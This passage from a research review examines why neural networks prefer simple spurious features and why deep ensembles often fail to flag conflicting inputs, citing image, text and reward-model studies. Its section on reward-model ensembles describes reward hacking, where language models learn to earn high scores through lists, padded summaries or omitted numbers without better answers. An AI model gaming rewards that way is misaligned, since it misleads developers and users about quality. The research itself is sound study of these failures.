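Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by how many settings of the weights implement each rule. Earlier theoretical work had argued that random weights are exponentially more likely to produce a function with a short description than one with a long description. To estimate each cue's complexity, the team looked for the smallest ResNet20 that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order matches the one in which the ResNet20 used the cues.

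They also took networks that already followed a particular cue, shifted their weights by varying amounts, and trained them again. Networks that began near the colour rule returned to it even after large shifts. Those that began near the shape, size or orientation rule moved towards colour as the shifts grew, although their original rule fitted the training pictures just as well. Shah and colleagues got a similar result when they took a network that already used seven-band features and, without shifting its weights, trained it on data with an added linear feature. The network came to rely partly on the linear feature. Starting weights therefore do not fully explain why training favours the simple rule.

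The bias was weaker on photographs of faces. Scimeca and colleagues arranged the data so that ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, and the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three accounted for all of their accuracy on ordinary faces, which suggests the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

The chest drains mentioned at the start are another example from real images. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, trained a network to detect collapsed lungs in a public collection of X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 for separating patients with a drain from healthy people, but only 0.74 for separating patients without a drain from healthy people. The network relied heavily on the drain but had also learned some signs of the disease itself. Real images seem to produce a milder bias than the synthetic data, though the drain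 and the disease did not always occur together in this collection.

Networks do not always rely on a spurious feature over the intended one. Murali and colleagues stacked pairs of pictures, with the spurious one above the intended one, and both predicted the label in training. They measured a picture's difficulty by the number of layers it takes for a network's classification of it to settle. They blanked out the upper picture to test whether a ResNet18 had learned the lower one.

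| Upper picture (spurious) | Lower picture (intended) | Easier picture | Accuracy with the upper picture blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | Clothing | Lower | 99% |
| Digit | Clothing | Upper | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | Japanese character | Lower | 98% |
| Digit | Japanese character | Upper | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | Digit | Lower | 99.5% |
| Japanese character, with a white patch in one class | Digit | Upper | 69% |

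These test pictures are cue-absent inputs for a network that relies on the upper picture, so an accuracy near 50% means it was guessing. The network learned the intended feature whenever that was the easier one. The designers' intentions don't affect which feature it learns, but simplicity bias helps them if the feature they want is easy to learn.

### Predicting the winner for text

In a study from August 2026, researchers tested whether a single number per feature could predict the winner of such contests. They paired up 37 features of text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and truthful or false. In one contest, they trained a classifier to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it sorted by language or by whether the text was code. The 663 workable pairs, each with two ways of matching up the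 values, gave 1,326 contests.

They ran every contest on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in two main ways: fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights, and probing, which fits a linear classifier to the model's internal activations without changing its weights. They measured the size of each win as the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the other on the conflict passages, the same scale as the logits above. Then, much as in chess ratings, they gave each feature a strength, chosen so that the difference between two strengths matched the size of the win as closely as possible.

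To test the strengths, they left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Triplets in which wins were transitive | 98.4% | 99.7% |

A triplet is transitive if, for example, language beats code, code beats hedging, and language also beats hedging. If a coin toss had decided every contest, the strengths would have predicted about 50% of the winners, and about 75% of the triplets would have been transitive.

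The strongest features included the language of the text and leetspeak, a spelling that replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data paired lying with emotional language. The resulting classifier labelled a passage in a flat tone as "not emotional" with log-odds of 5.6, a confidence of 99.6%, although every sentence in it was false, including one that attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. Anyone training a lie detector on such data could get an emotion detector that classifies unemotional lies as honest with high confidence.

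The researchers explain which rule a probe settles on by how far each feature moves the activations. The probe's score on a conflict passage depends on the square of one distance minus the square of the other, the same form as a² − b² in the linear example. These distances were less accurate at predicting which rule fine-tuning would settle on.

The researchers advise some caution and rate the project slightly below the rigour of an interim update from a research training programme. AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers' biggest worry is that language models also wrote and checked most of the test passages. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%.

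If the results hold, the winner is not mainly random. A fair coin toss can be predicted only half the time in the long run, so a success rate of 92.4% means that at most about 15% of the fine-tuning contests were even tosses. The shared starting model could explain some of the regularity, since a new random seed does not change what Qwen3-1.7B learned before fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning ranking was similar in four other language models, two of them from other developers, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.92. Together with the ten starting points used by Scimeca and colleagues, this indicates that the features predict the winner better than the seed does.

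### Near ties

Chance matters more when two features are about equally strong. In the two-layer example with a = b = 1, if the background weight starts out twice as large as the shape weight, it stays twice as large. The desert cow then gets a logit of 3.3 and a confidence of about 97%, but with a different seed, the opposite label could get the same confidence.

In the text study, repeating the fine-tuning on the same data sometimes changed which feature won a near tie. In about 40% of the near-tie runs, neither feature won, and the model confidently gave almost every passage the same label. Murali and colleagues also found wide variation for one of their six pairs, the one with the smallest difference in difficulty. Its accuracy of 69%, in the last row of their table, is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

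In an appendix to their paper, Shah and colleagues describe training networks independently on data with 50 equally simple five-band features. Different networks relied on different features, and each was right on about 75% of the test data because the training set was small. Averaging five networks into an ensemble raised accuracy by about 15%, and averaging ten raised it by about 20%.

They repeated the experiment with one noisy linear feature and many clean seven-band features. Every network now relied on the linear feature, and they all made mistakes on the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks were as insensitive to the complex features as a single network, and had the same 75% accuracy. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles may improve accuracy in practice by combining several simple features, such as colour and texture, without learning complex ones such as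 shape.

### What makes a feature simple

The evidence suggests that the ranking of features that determines which rule a network learns depends partly on the model, the training method and how the features are combined. Designers therefore can't rely on one fixed ranking to predict the rule.

A network's design can determine whether it can use a feature. Murali and colleagues give the example of sorting images of digits into even and odd, with a white patch in the bottom left corner of every even digit's image and in the bottom right corner of every odd one's. A Deep Sets network processes small pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position, so it cannot use the patch's location. A fully connected network can use it, and learns the patch instead of the digit.

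Pretraining matters as well. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compared how well ten models told pairs of CIFAR-100 classes apart. The models broadly agreed on which pairs were hard, but some agreed only weakly, such as a classical support vector machine and a classifier built on a network pretrained with a billion Instagram images. The distance between classes in the raw pictures explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty for a ResNet18. This evidence is indirect because the study measured how hard classes are to separate, not which of two features in a picture a model relies on.

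In the text study, fine-tuning and probing produced considerably different rankings, with a rank correlation of only 0.63. Scale also had an effect. In a model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, with the largest gain for harmful advice.

Reversing the correlation between two features sometimes changed which one the model learned. A model trained to tell confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned the mood, but it learned the confidence when the researchers paired confident with sad and hedged with happy. A single strength for each feature cannot explain this, because the two features were the same in both cases. Such reversals were uncommon and occurred almost only under fine-tuning, usually with features that the model represents in similar ways. The researchers could not find a rule that predicts them.

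Designers can also influence which rule the model learns by naming the intended feature in the prompt, for example by asking the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain. Under fine-tuning, this usually moved the classifier towards the named feature, even when the classifier had favoured the other feature without the instruction. The instruction barely affected the probes. The labelled examples still fit both rules equally well, but the instruction can steer the model towards one of them. This only helps designers who already know which feature they want and can describe it.

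## Why networks trained from different seeds agree

An ensemble can reveal a conflict only if its members learn different rules. Simplicity bias tends to favour the same feature across random seeds, so the members of an ensemble trained on data with a complete spurious correlation will probably all learn the same rule. They would then all label the cow in the desert "camel" from its background, although a rule based on the animal fits the training pictures just as well.

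Rearranging the earlier definition of disagreement splits the ensemble's total uncertainty into two parts. With H for entropy, p_m for the probabilities from member m and p̄ for their average over all M members,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + disagreement.

Researchers usually treat the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the label itself, and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which better information could remove. The disagreement is never negative, and it is zero only if every member gives the same probabilities. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. If someone picks a member at random and draws a label from its probabilities, the disagreement is the average number of bits the label provides about which member it came from.

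A single dissenting member raises this score sharply. If four of five members give "camel" 99% for the desert cow and the fifth gives "cow" 99%, the disagreement is 0.65 bits out of a possible 1. If all five give "camel" 99.97%, as the linear classifier did, the disagreement is zero and the total uncertainty is only about 0.004 bits. Whether the ensemble flags the desert cow therefore depends on whether training produces a member that disagrees.

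### The argument in steps

The case for expecting no alarm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Disagreement reveals a conflict only if the members apply different rules.
2. The members are draws from what the training procedure produces, not from the fitting set.
3. Under a complete spurious correlation, those draws concentrate on one rule.
4. So the members give the same answer on conflict inputs, and the disagreement stays near zero.

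Ensemble members that learn different rules will, almost by definition, disagree on some inputs. Members that share a rule can also disagree when the feature it relies on is faint or missing, but that disagreement is not evidence of a rival rule. A high disagreement score therefore does not prove that there is a conflict either.

An ensemble contains only functions that training found, but the fitting set also includes functions that training is very unlikely to find. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) describe a deep ensemble's disagreement as the uncertainty due to randomness in training, with the data held fixed. If every seed led to the background rule, the disagreement would be zero for the desert cow, even though the animal rule would still be in the fitting set.

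The remaining claim, that training concentrates on one rule, is empirical. Stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues showed that it is false for some networks and datasets. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) report that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models, so they added a training penalty to make the models differ.

### What a seed can change in the linear example

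In the linear example, every training picture has the form y(a, b), so every gradient step moves the weights in the direction (a, b). The order of the pictures makes no difference. The starting weights have a component along (a, b), which training adjusts, and a component at right angles to it, which training never touches. Call the size of this second component t. A classifier that stops at a training logit of 10 then gives the desert cow a logit of

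10(a² − b²)/(a² + b²) + 2abt/√(a² + b²).

With a = 3 and b = 1, this is 8 + 1.9t. The seed affects it only through t, which has the same standard deviation as the starting weights. The table shows how often a member would give the less common label for the desert cow and for a cow against a blank wall.

| Standard deviation of starting weights | Desert cow's logit | Members that label the desert cow "cow" | Members that label the blank-wall cow "camel" |
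|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 ± 0.19 | Practically none | Practically none |
| 1 | 8 ± 1.9 | About 1 in 80,000 | 15% |
| 5 | 8 ± 9.5 | About 20% | 42% |

With the smallest starting weights, a network would have to be 42 standard deviations from the average to disagree with the rest, so all the networks in even an enormous ensemble would give the same answer. The ensemble's disagreement on the desert cow is less than 0.00001 bits.

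Starting weights with a standard deviation of 5 do produce dissent, but they are larger than the weights of 3 and 1 that the classifier would learn if it started at zero. Even then, about a third of five-member ensembles would be unanimous. Longer training reduces the dissent because the logit grows while t stays the same. At a training logit of 20, the desert cow's logit is 16 ± 9.5, and fewer than 5% of the members label it "cow". Weight decay also reduces the dissent, by shrinking t.

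The blank-wall column shows that an ensemble can respond to missing evidence and still overlook a conflict. Without the background, the classifier relies only on its small shape weight, whose sign can easily change with the seed. On the desert cow, the background weight is large enough that the same variation doesn't change the prediction.

If the pictures vary, the training steps no longer all point the same way and can change both components. But the maximum-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues still applies, so a linear classifier tends toward the same direction whatever the seed.

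### Equally strong features

When the two features are equally strong, the first term of the formula vanishes. If the starting weights are all zero, every member gives the desert cow a 50% probability for each label. If they instead have a standard deviation of 0.1, with a = b = 1, most members give "camel" between 43% and 57%. The total uncertainty is then almost 1 bit, but nearly all of it is the members' own entropy, and only about 0.004 bits come from disagreement between them.

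The ensemble would give the same output for a photograph too blurred to show the animal or the background. The output does show that the answer is uncertain, but the decomposition classes the uncertainty as label noise. A user who accepted this would conclude that more data could not help, although one labelled photograph of a cow on sand would be enough to decide between the animal rule and the background rule. Counting votes instead of comparing probabilities does not solve the problem, because about half of the members lean slightly towards "cow" and half towards "camel", and they would split the same way on the blurred photograph.

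*Position* (2025) argues that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. It shows a related mistake in a simple regression problem where the data contained almost no noise but a deep ensemble's predictions were systematically off. The ensemble attributed this error to noise and reported low epistemic uncertainty.

An exact tie is a fragile case, though. In the two-layer version of the example, members with different seeds could confidently contradict each other.

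### Tests under a complete correlation

Neural networks can vary in many more ways than a classifier with two weights, so the claim needs testing on real training runs. Lee and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds after removing all images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the training set. They measured accuracy on the worst group in the test set, where random guessing would score 50%.

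| Method, with two members or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with labels used to choose the better member | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to disagree on unlabelled new pictures | 82.4% |

In the middle row, using labels from the new data to choose the better member raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so it is unlikely that either member relied mainly on the bird. If one had, and the averaged prediction had scored low only because a member relying on the background outweighed it, choosing the better member would have raised accuracy much more. The last row shows that a network could learn a much better rule from the same labelled pictures when it also had unlabelled pictures containing the missing combinations.

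A two-member ensemble is a limited test, however, because if one seed in fifty led to the bird rule, neither member would learn it 96% of the time. The result is evidence against an even split between the rules, but not against a rare exception. The ordinary networks also didn't follow the background alone, since they scored well above zero. In another table of the paper, a single standard network scored only 7.0%. Averaging two such networks could hardly raise accuracy to 34.8%, so the training settings probably differed, and comparisons within the table above are safer than comparisons between the two tables.

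Lee and colleagues also trained networks on points with three coordinates, each of which could predict the label. They measured how strongly each network's output correlated with each coordinate. The independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three, while each head trained to disagree relied much more on particular coordinates. So networks trained from different seeds can agree on a mixture of features as well as on a single feature.

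An ensemble can also miss a conflict when all its members learn the same mixture of features. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to three equally strong coordinates and has a logit of 10 on the training examples. If two coordinates of a new input indicate "camel" and one indicates "cow", the logit is 3.3, which gives "camel" a confidence of 97%. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 would change that logit by only about 0.16. Every member would therefore predict "camel" with high confidence, although a rule that uses only the third coordinate also fits the training data and would predict "cow".

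These results agree with those of Shah and colleagues, whose ensembles were diverse only when the competing features were equally simple.

### Diversity on unfamiliar pictures

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but notes that their advantage shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated. An ensemble's total uncertainty usually rises on unfamiliar pictures. A common explanation is that the members agree less when the training data no longer constrain them. If that were right, we might expect them to agree less on conflict inputs too.

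Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this explanation with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They compared the ordinary test pictures with newly collected ones, pictures from another source, and artificially corrupted ones. In place of entropy, they mainly used the variance of the members' probabilities, which allows the same kind of split:

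ensemble uncertainty = diversity + average uncertainty of a single member.

Diversity was higher on the unfamiliar pictures, but single networks were also less certain about them. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar pictures on which single networks were equally uncertain, average diversity was almost identical. The differences were either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

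The formula allows members to be confident and still contradict each other, which would combine high diversity with low single-member uncertainty. In these experiments, however, diversity mostly followed the uncertainty of a single network. If the pattern extends to conflict inputs, networks will disagree no more about a desert cow classified with 99.97% confidence than about an ordinary picture with the same confidence. This is an extrapolation, because Abe and colleagues studied averages over ordinary shifts in the data, not pictures in which two predictive features conflict.

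Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with one wider network of similar overall performance. Both improved on a single ResNet18 for mostly the same images. They accept that ensembles are more accurate and less overconfident than their members, but conclude that a larger single network can provide the same benefits. They found similar results for ensembles that combined different network designs, so mixing designs does not by itself guarantee more useful diversity.

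Agreement can be even stronger among networks that process graphs, such as maps of road sensors. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained members converged to very similar predictions, a failure it calls epistemic collapse. They still agreed under covariate shift, where their errors grew, and ensembling improved the loss by less than 3%. According to the paper, such collapse in ordinary deep learning has appeared mainly in very large networks or ensembles. The finding therefore needs further tests before it can be generalised to image classifiers.

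### Training more members

Training a larger ensemble can help, but it may take many networks to include a rule that few seeds produce. Suppose 2% of seeds lead to the animal rule and the rest to the background rule. The chance that none of five networks learns the animal rule is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. An engineer would have to train 149 networks to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

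The disagreement would also be small. If one of the 149 members confidently labels the desert cow "cow", it is about 0.06 bits. With three such members, the expected number, it is about 0.14 bits. The user would have to distinguish this from the occasional disagreement that random errors cause on ordinary pictures.

The 2% rate is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true rate for a given dataset in advance. An ensemble of five could be unanimous whether the rate is 0%, 2% or even 20%. In the linear example with small starting weights, the rate is almost zero, and no feasible number of members would help.

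### Resampling the data

Members could also differ in their training data. In the bootstrap, a standard statistical method, each model gets its own sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, so some pictures appear several times and others not at all. A variant keeps every picture but gives each one a random weight.

Jain and Bates used the weighted variant to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the seed and how much from the data. They trained several networks with different seeds on each reweighted copy of a dataset, then split the total disagreement into the average disagreement among networks that share a copy and the further disagreement between copies. They did this for two sets of photographs, one set of skin-lesion images, and one set of news articles.

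| Dataset | Disagreement from resampling, relative to that from seeds | Ordinary ensemble's disagreement, relative to that from seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Seeds accounted for more of the disagreement than resampling on all four datasets, and an ordinary deep ensemble captured most of the part due to seeds. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture the larger component of epistemic uncertainty. This supports using deep ensembles on data like these, but both components measure variation among the networks that training produces, so neither reflects a rule that training never produces under any seed or resample.

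Resampling can't remove a complete spurious correlation. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, every cow in every resample does too. In the linear example, resampling changes nothing, because each picture moves the weights in the same direction.

If the collection does contain exceptions, resampling could help by giving them more weight in some copies, but it could also remove them. When a collection of 1,000 pictures contains one exception, an ordinary bootstrap sample of the same size omits it about 37% of the time, and the ensemble member trained on that sample gets data in which the correlation is complete.

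### The Bayesian reading

Some researchers interpret deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it to a posterior by giving more weight to models that fit the data better. Jain and Bates cite Wilson and Izmailov (2020) for this interpretation and summarise the general idea as treating ensemble members as high-quality samples from the posterior.

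If two rules assign the same probabilities to all the training labels, Bayes' rule leaves their relative weight unchanged:

posterior odds = prior odds × 1.

If the prior gives equal weight to the animal rule and the background rule, and none to any other, the posterior stays evenly split no matter how many cows on grass the training set contains. The disagreement on the desert cow would then be close to 1 bit. A Bayesian can therefore reply that actual ensembles miss the conflict because they contain too small a range of rules, and that a wide enough prior would restore the disagreement.

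In the linear example, the reply is right. Under a very wide prior that favours no direction of the weights, the training pictures exclude only the directions that give a camel on sand a negative logit, which leaves 180 degrees of directions. The angle between a camel on sand, (3, 1), and the desert cow, (3, −1), is 37 degrees, so about 20% of the remaining directions (37 of 180 degrees) label the desert cow "cow". An ensemble with small starting weights would contain no classifier that does this.

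The same prior produces disagreement on other pictures too.

| Picture | Share of the posterior with the less common label | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Camel on sand, both features at their usual strength | 0% | 0 bits |
| Camel on sand, background half as strong as usual | 8% | 0.42 bits |
| Cow in the desert | 20% | 0.73 bits |
| Cow against a blank wall | 40% | 0.97 bits |

An alarm set low enough to flag the desert cow with some margin would soon flag ordinary camels on faint sand too, because the wide prior includes odd rules. One such rule counts a camel's shape as evidence for "cow" but gives the background so much weight that it still labels every training picture correctly. More varied training pictures would exclude some of these rules. With a neural network, though, far more strange functions fit the data, and a prior that gave them all substantial weight would produce disagreement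 on nearly every new picture.

A prior spread widely over a network's weights may still put most of its probability on a few rules. Scimeca and colleagues attributed the preference for colour to the much larger share of weight settings that implement a colour rule. If the prior gives the rival rule a probability of 2%, the disagreement on a conflict input is at most about 0.14 bits, and with a probability of 0.1% it is about 0.01 bits. Perfect Bayesian computation would not change these figures. The designer would have to choose a prior that favours the rival rule more, which requires some idea of what a plausible rival looks like. Lee and colleagues recommend spreading belief over all the hypotheses that fit the data, but say that this is very hard in practice because there are so many.

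Jain and Bates prove that if the data can identify the right parameters and certain other conditions hold, Bayesian disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of training examples n grows, and their bootstrap estimate approaches it. A complete spurious correlation violates the identifiability condition, so the result does not apply. In the linear example, changing the weights by any multiple of (1, −3) leaves the outputs on the training pictures unchanged, so even infinitely many such pictures could not determine the weights' component in that direction. With the very wide prior, the 20% share would remain. Jain and Bates acknowledge that identifiability is a doubtful assumption for deep networks.

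### Reward models that share errors

The seeds had more influence in a larger test, which used ensembles of reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one, and then train the language model to earn high scores. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble should make this harder if its members make different errors.

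Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times. On held-out data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half of the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more. This is evidence that seeds can affect what a model learns, and it shows that changing only the fine-tuning seed misses much of the potential variation between models.

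The additional variation from different pretraining seeds helped on a summarisation task. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and a still larger reward model compared each chosen summary with the original language model's output. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the comparisons when a single reward model picked them, 87.3% with an ensemble of different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with an ensemble of different pretraining seeds.

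But even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking. When the researchers trained language models against them, the outputs changed in ways that most or all of the members rewarded:

- An assistant gave about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training against three of the five individual members had the same effect.
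- Summaries became twice as long and copied much longer passages from the original text.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

These are not cases of a complete spurious correlation. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the preferred and rejected assistant answers contained lists about equally often, so this simple count does not explain why the ensemble members shared a preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Ensembles helped little on the factual accuracy task, and they suspect that every reward model there led to the same simple strategy of writing less.

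Using models from different developers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it according to the average judgment of four models from different families, including the one being trained. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

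*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models can reduce reward hacking. If the averaged reward is close to the true reward on the original model's outputs, the improvement from training carries over to the true reward. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between the reward models, so errors they share can keep the average from getting that close.

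Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. In a simple version of their model, judge j gives an answer the score

q + c + u_j,

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all judges share, and u_j is judge j's own error. If the errors are independent and there are J judges, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

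expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Increasing the number of judges, J, removes only their individual errors from the average. The shared error c remains and does not affect the disagreement between judges, so the average can be badly wrong even when disagreement is low.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can recover the shared error from the judges' scores alone. If the true quality were higher by some amount and the shared error lower by the same amount, every score would be the same. Likewise, if every member of an ensemble labels the desert cow "camel", nobody can tell from their outputs whether this is the right answer or a shared mistake, because that depends on what the designers wanted.

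Afrin and Shihab's experiments are small but support the same conclusion. In one of them, four judges reduced the error variance only about as much as 1.5 independent judges would have. If the correlation between their errors stayed the same, even an unlimited number of such judges would reduce it only about as much as 1.8 independent ones. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the experiments measured quality with another model's scores, and errors in those scores look like errors that all the judges share.

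Another experiment used mathematics problems with known answers. Five judges together selected a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did, although the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems. Known answers are outside evidence that can expose a shared error. For the cow in the desert, that evidence would be a label from someone who knows what the classifier is for.

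## Cases in which differently seeded networks do disagree

Networks that differ only in their random seed sometimes behave very differently on new inputs. This is the strongest evidence against the argument that ensembles miss conflicts. D'Amour and colleagues collected much of it with stress tests, which measure a model on inputs likely to expose a particular weakness.

In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were trained on ImageNet with only the seed changed. On average, they labelled 75.9% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

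Another case involved BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which was used to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Every copy's accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%. In the stress test, the correlation between a copy's choices and the typical gender of the occupations in the sentence ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Ordinary accuracy barely predicted which copies relied most on the stereotype.

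D'Amour and colleagues also measured how often two of the image networks labeled the same picture differently. On average, two networks differed on 16% of the ordinary ImageNet test pictures and on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. So the members of an ensemble of these networks would disagree much more often on the unfamiliar pictures.

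But these networks mislabeled about 24% of ordinary test pictures, so they did not belong to a fitting set with near-zero error. They were also choosing among a thousand classes, so two networks that are both wrong about a picture can give different wrong labels. Pixelation removes fine detail, which weakens the evidence for the right label without adding clear evidence for another. The pixelated pictures are therefore closer to the foggy pictures discussed earlier than to the cow in the desert.

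### A hundred copies of BERT

A test on sentence pairs comes closer to a conflict between two rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for judging whether the second sentence follows from the first. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs, and two copies agreed on the label for 93.1% of these pairs on average.

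They then tested the copies on HANS, the set of sentence pairs used to detect models that rely on shared words. The table covers pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Random guessing would score 50%.

| First sentence → second sentence | Accuracy across copies | Mean | Two copies disagree, at most | Five copies all wrong, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0–66% | 19% | 31% | 35% |
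| The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4–76% | 41% | 48% | 7% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0–4% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced (and similar pairs) | 1–14% | 5% | 10% | 77% |
| If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept (and similar pairs) | 3–24% | 13% | 23% | 50% |

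The last two columns follow from the mean accuracy. HANS has only two answers, so if a share q of the copies gets a pair right, two random copies disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q), and five random copies are all wrong with probability of about (1 − q)⁵. If some pairs are harder than others, the average probability of disagreement is lower than the table shows, and the average probability that all five are wrong is higher.

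On the first two kinds of pair, the members of an ensemble would often disagree. On the passive sentences in the third row, almost every answer is wrong, but two copies disagree at most 2% of the time, compared with about 7% on ordinary test pairs. The comparison is rough because the ordinary test has three possible answers. Still, a user who relied on disagreement would probably consider the passive sentences safer than ordinary text.

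The same 100 copies therefore produced a useful signal for some conflicts and hardly any for others. McCoy and colleagues found wide variation in only one of the six main HANS categories, the one that includes the first three rows of the table, and even there the copies did not vary widely on passive sentences.

They suggest that the training loss has many low points that are about equally easy to reach, so small differences between runs determine where a copy ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. In that work, the copies that did relatively well on the category where results varied lay in a different low-loss region of the space of possible weights from the copies that failed.

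Shared words also didn't perfectly predict the label. In one ordinary test pair, the first sentence describes a character leaving one horse behind and borrowing another, and the second swaps the horses. The second sentence shares most of its words with the first but doesn't follow from it. All 100 copies got this pair wrong.

### Coloured digits and a missing cue

In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) found strong disagreement even when a spurious feature was perfectly correlated with the class. They grouped the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and coloured the images red, green or blue according to class. They trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images and tested them on the digit 0, which was not in the training data.

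When 95% or 100% of the training images had the class colour, each member was almost certain of its answer, but the members chose different classes. Their disagreement was close to 1.58 bits, the maximum for three classes, which occurs when each of the three members is certain of a different class. When the training images had no added colour, disagreement varied widely and was rarely that high.

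The test images were the original, uncoloured zeros. For a network that relies on colour, these are cue-absent inputs, so the result is not a direct counterexample. A red 7 would be a conflict input, because it belongs to the first class by colour and to the third by shape. Wimmer and colleagues do not report a test with such images, so all three members could still put a red 7 in the first class.

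That reading is an inference, but the accuracy figures support it. On uncoloured digits from 1 to 9, the ensemble scored 97% when none of the training images were coloured, 95% when half were, and 41% when all were. Guessing would score about 33%. The networks trained on fully coloured images had learned little about shape, so they had little basis for an answer without the colour.

The members' high confidence is harder to explain, since the classifier in the linear example was unsure about the cow against the blank wall. One possible reason is that a white digit on a screen is an equal mixture of red, green and blue. Suppose a red digit gives its class a score of 40 and the other classes 0, and green and blue digits work the same way. A white digit could then give all three classes a score of about 40. If the seed makes one of these scores 10% higher, that class gets a confidence of 96%.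 Each member could therefore be confident without good evidence for its class.

The published charts also show only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence. If three members each picked one of three classes at random, they would all pick different ones on 22% of images, which is enough to fill the charts with near-maximal disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues say such disagreement occurs on most of the test images, but the charts alone don't establish that.

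A missing cue does not always produce lasting disagreement. In another version, a single coloured pixel in the corner of each image indicated the class. Disagreement on the uncoloured zeros was weaker, and when every training image had the pixel, the members began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the members can all learn the same shortcut without any disagreement.

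### Conflicting and unfamiliar backgrounds

In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Delft University of Technology), Hidayat (2026) tested the same networks on conflict inputs and on inputs similar to cue-absent ones. The training pictures showed black handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had its own set of background photographs, so the background always predicted the label.

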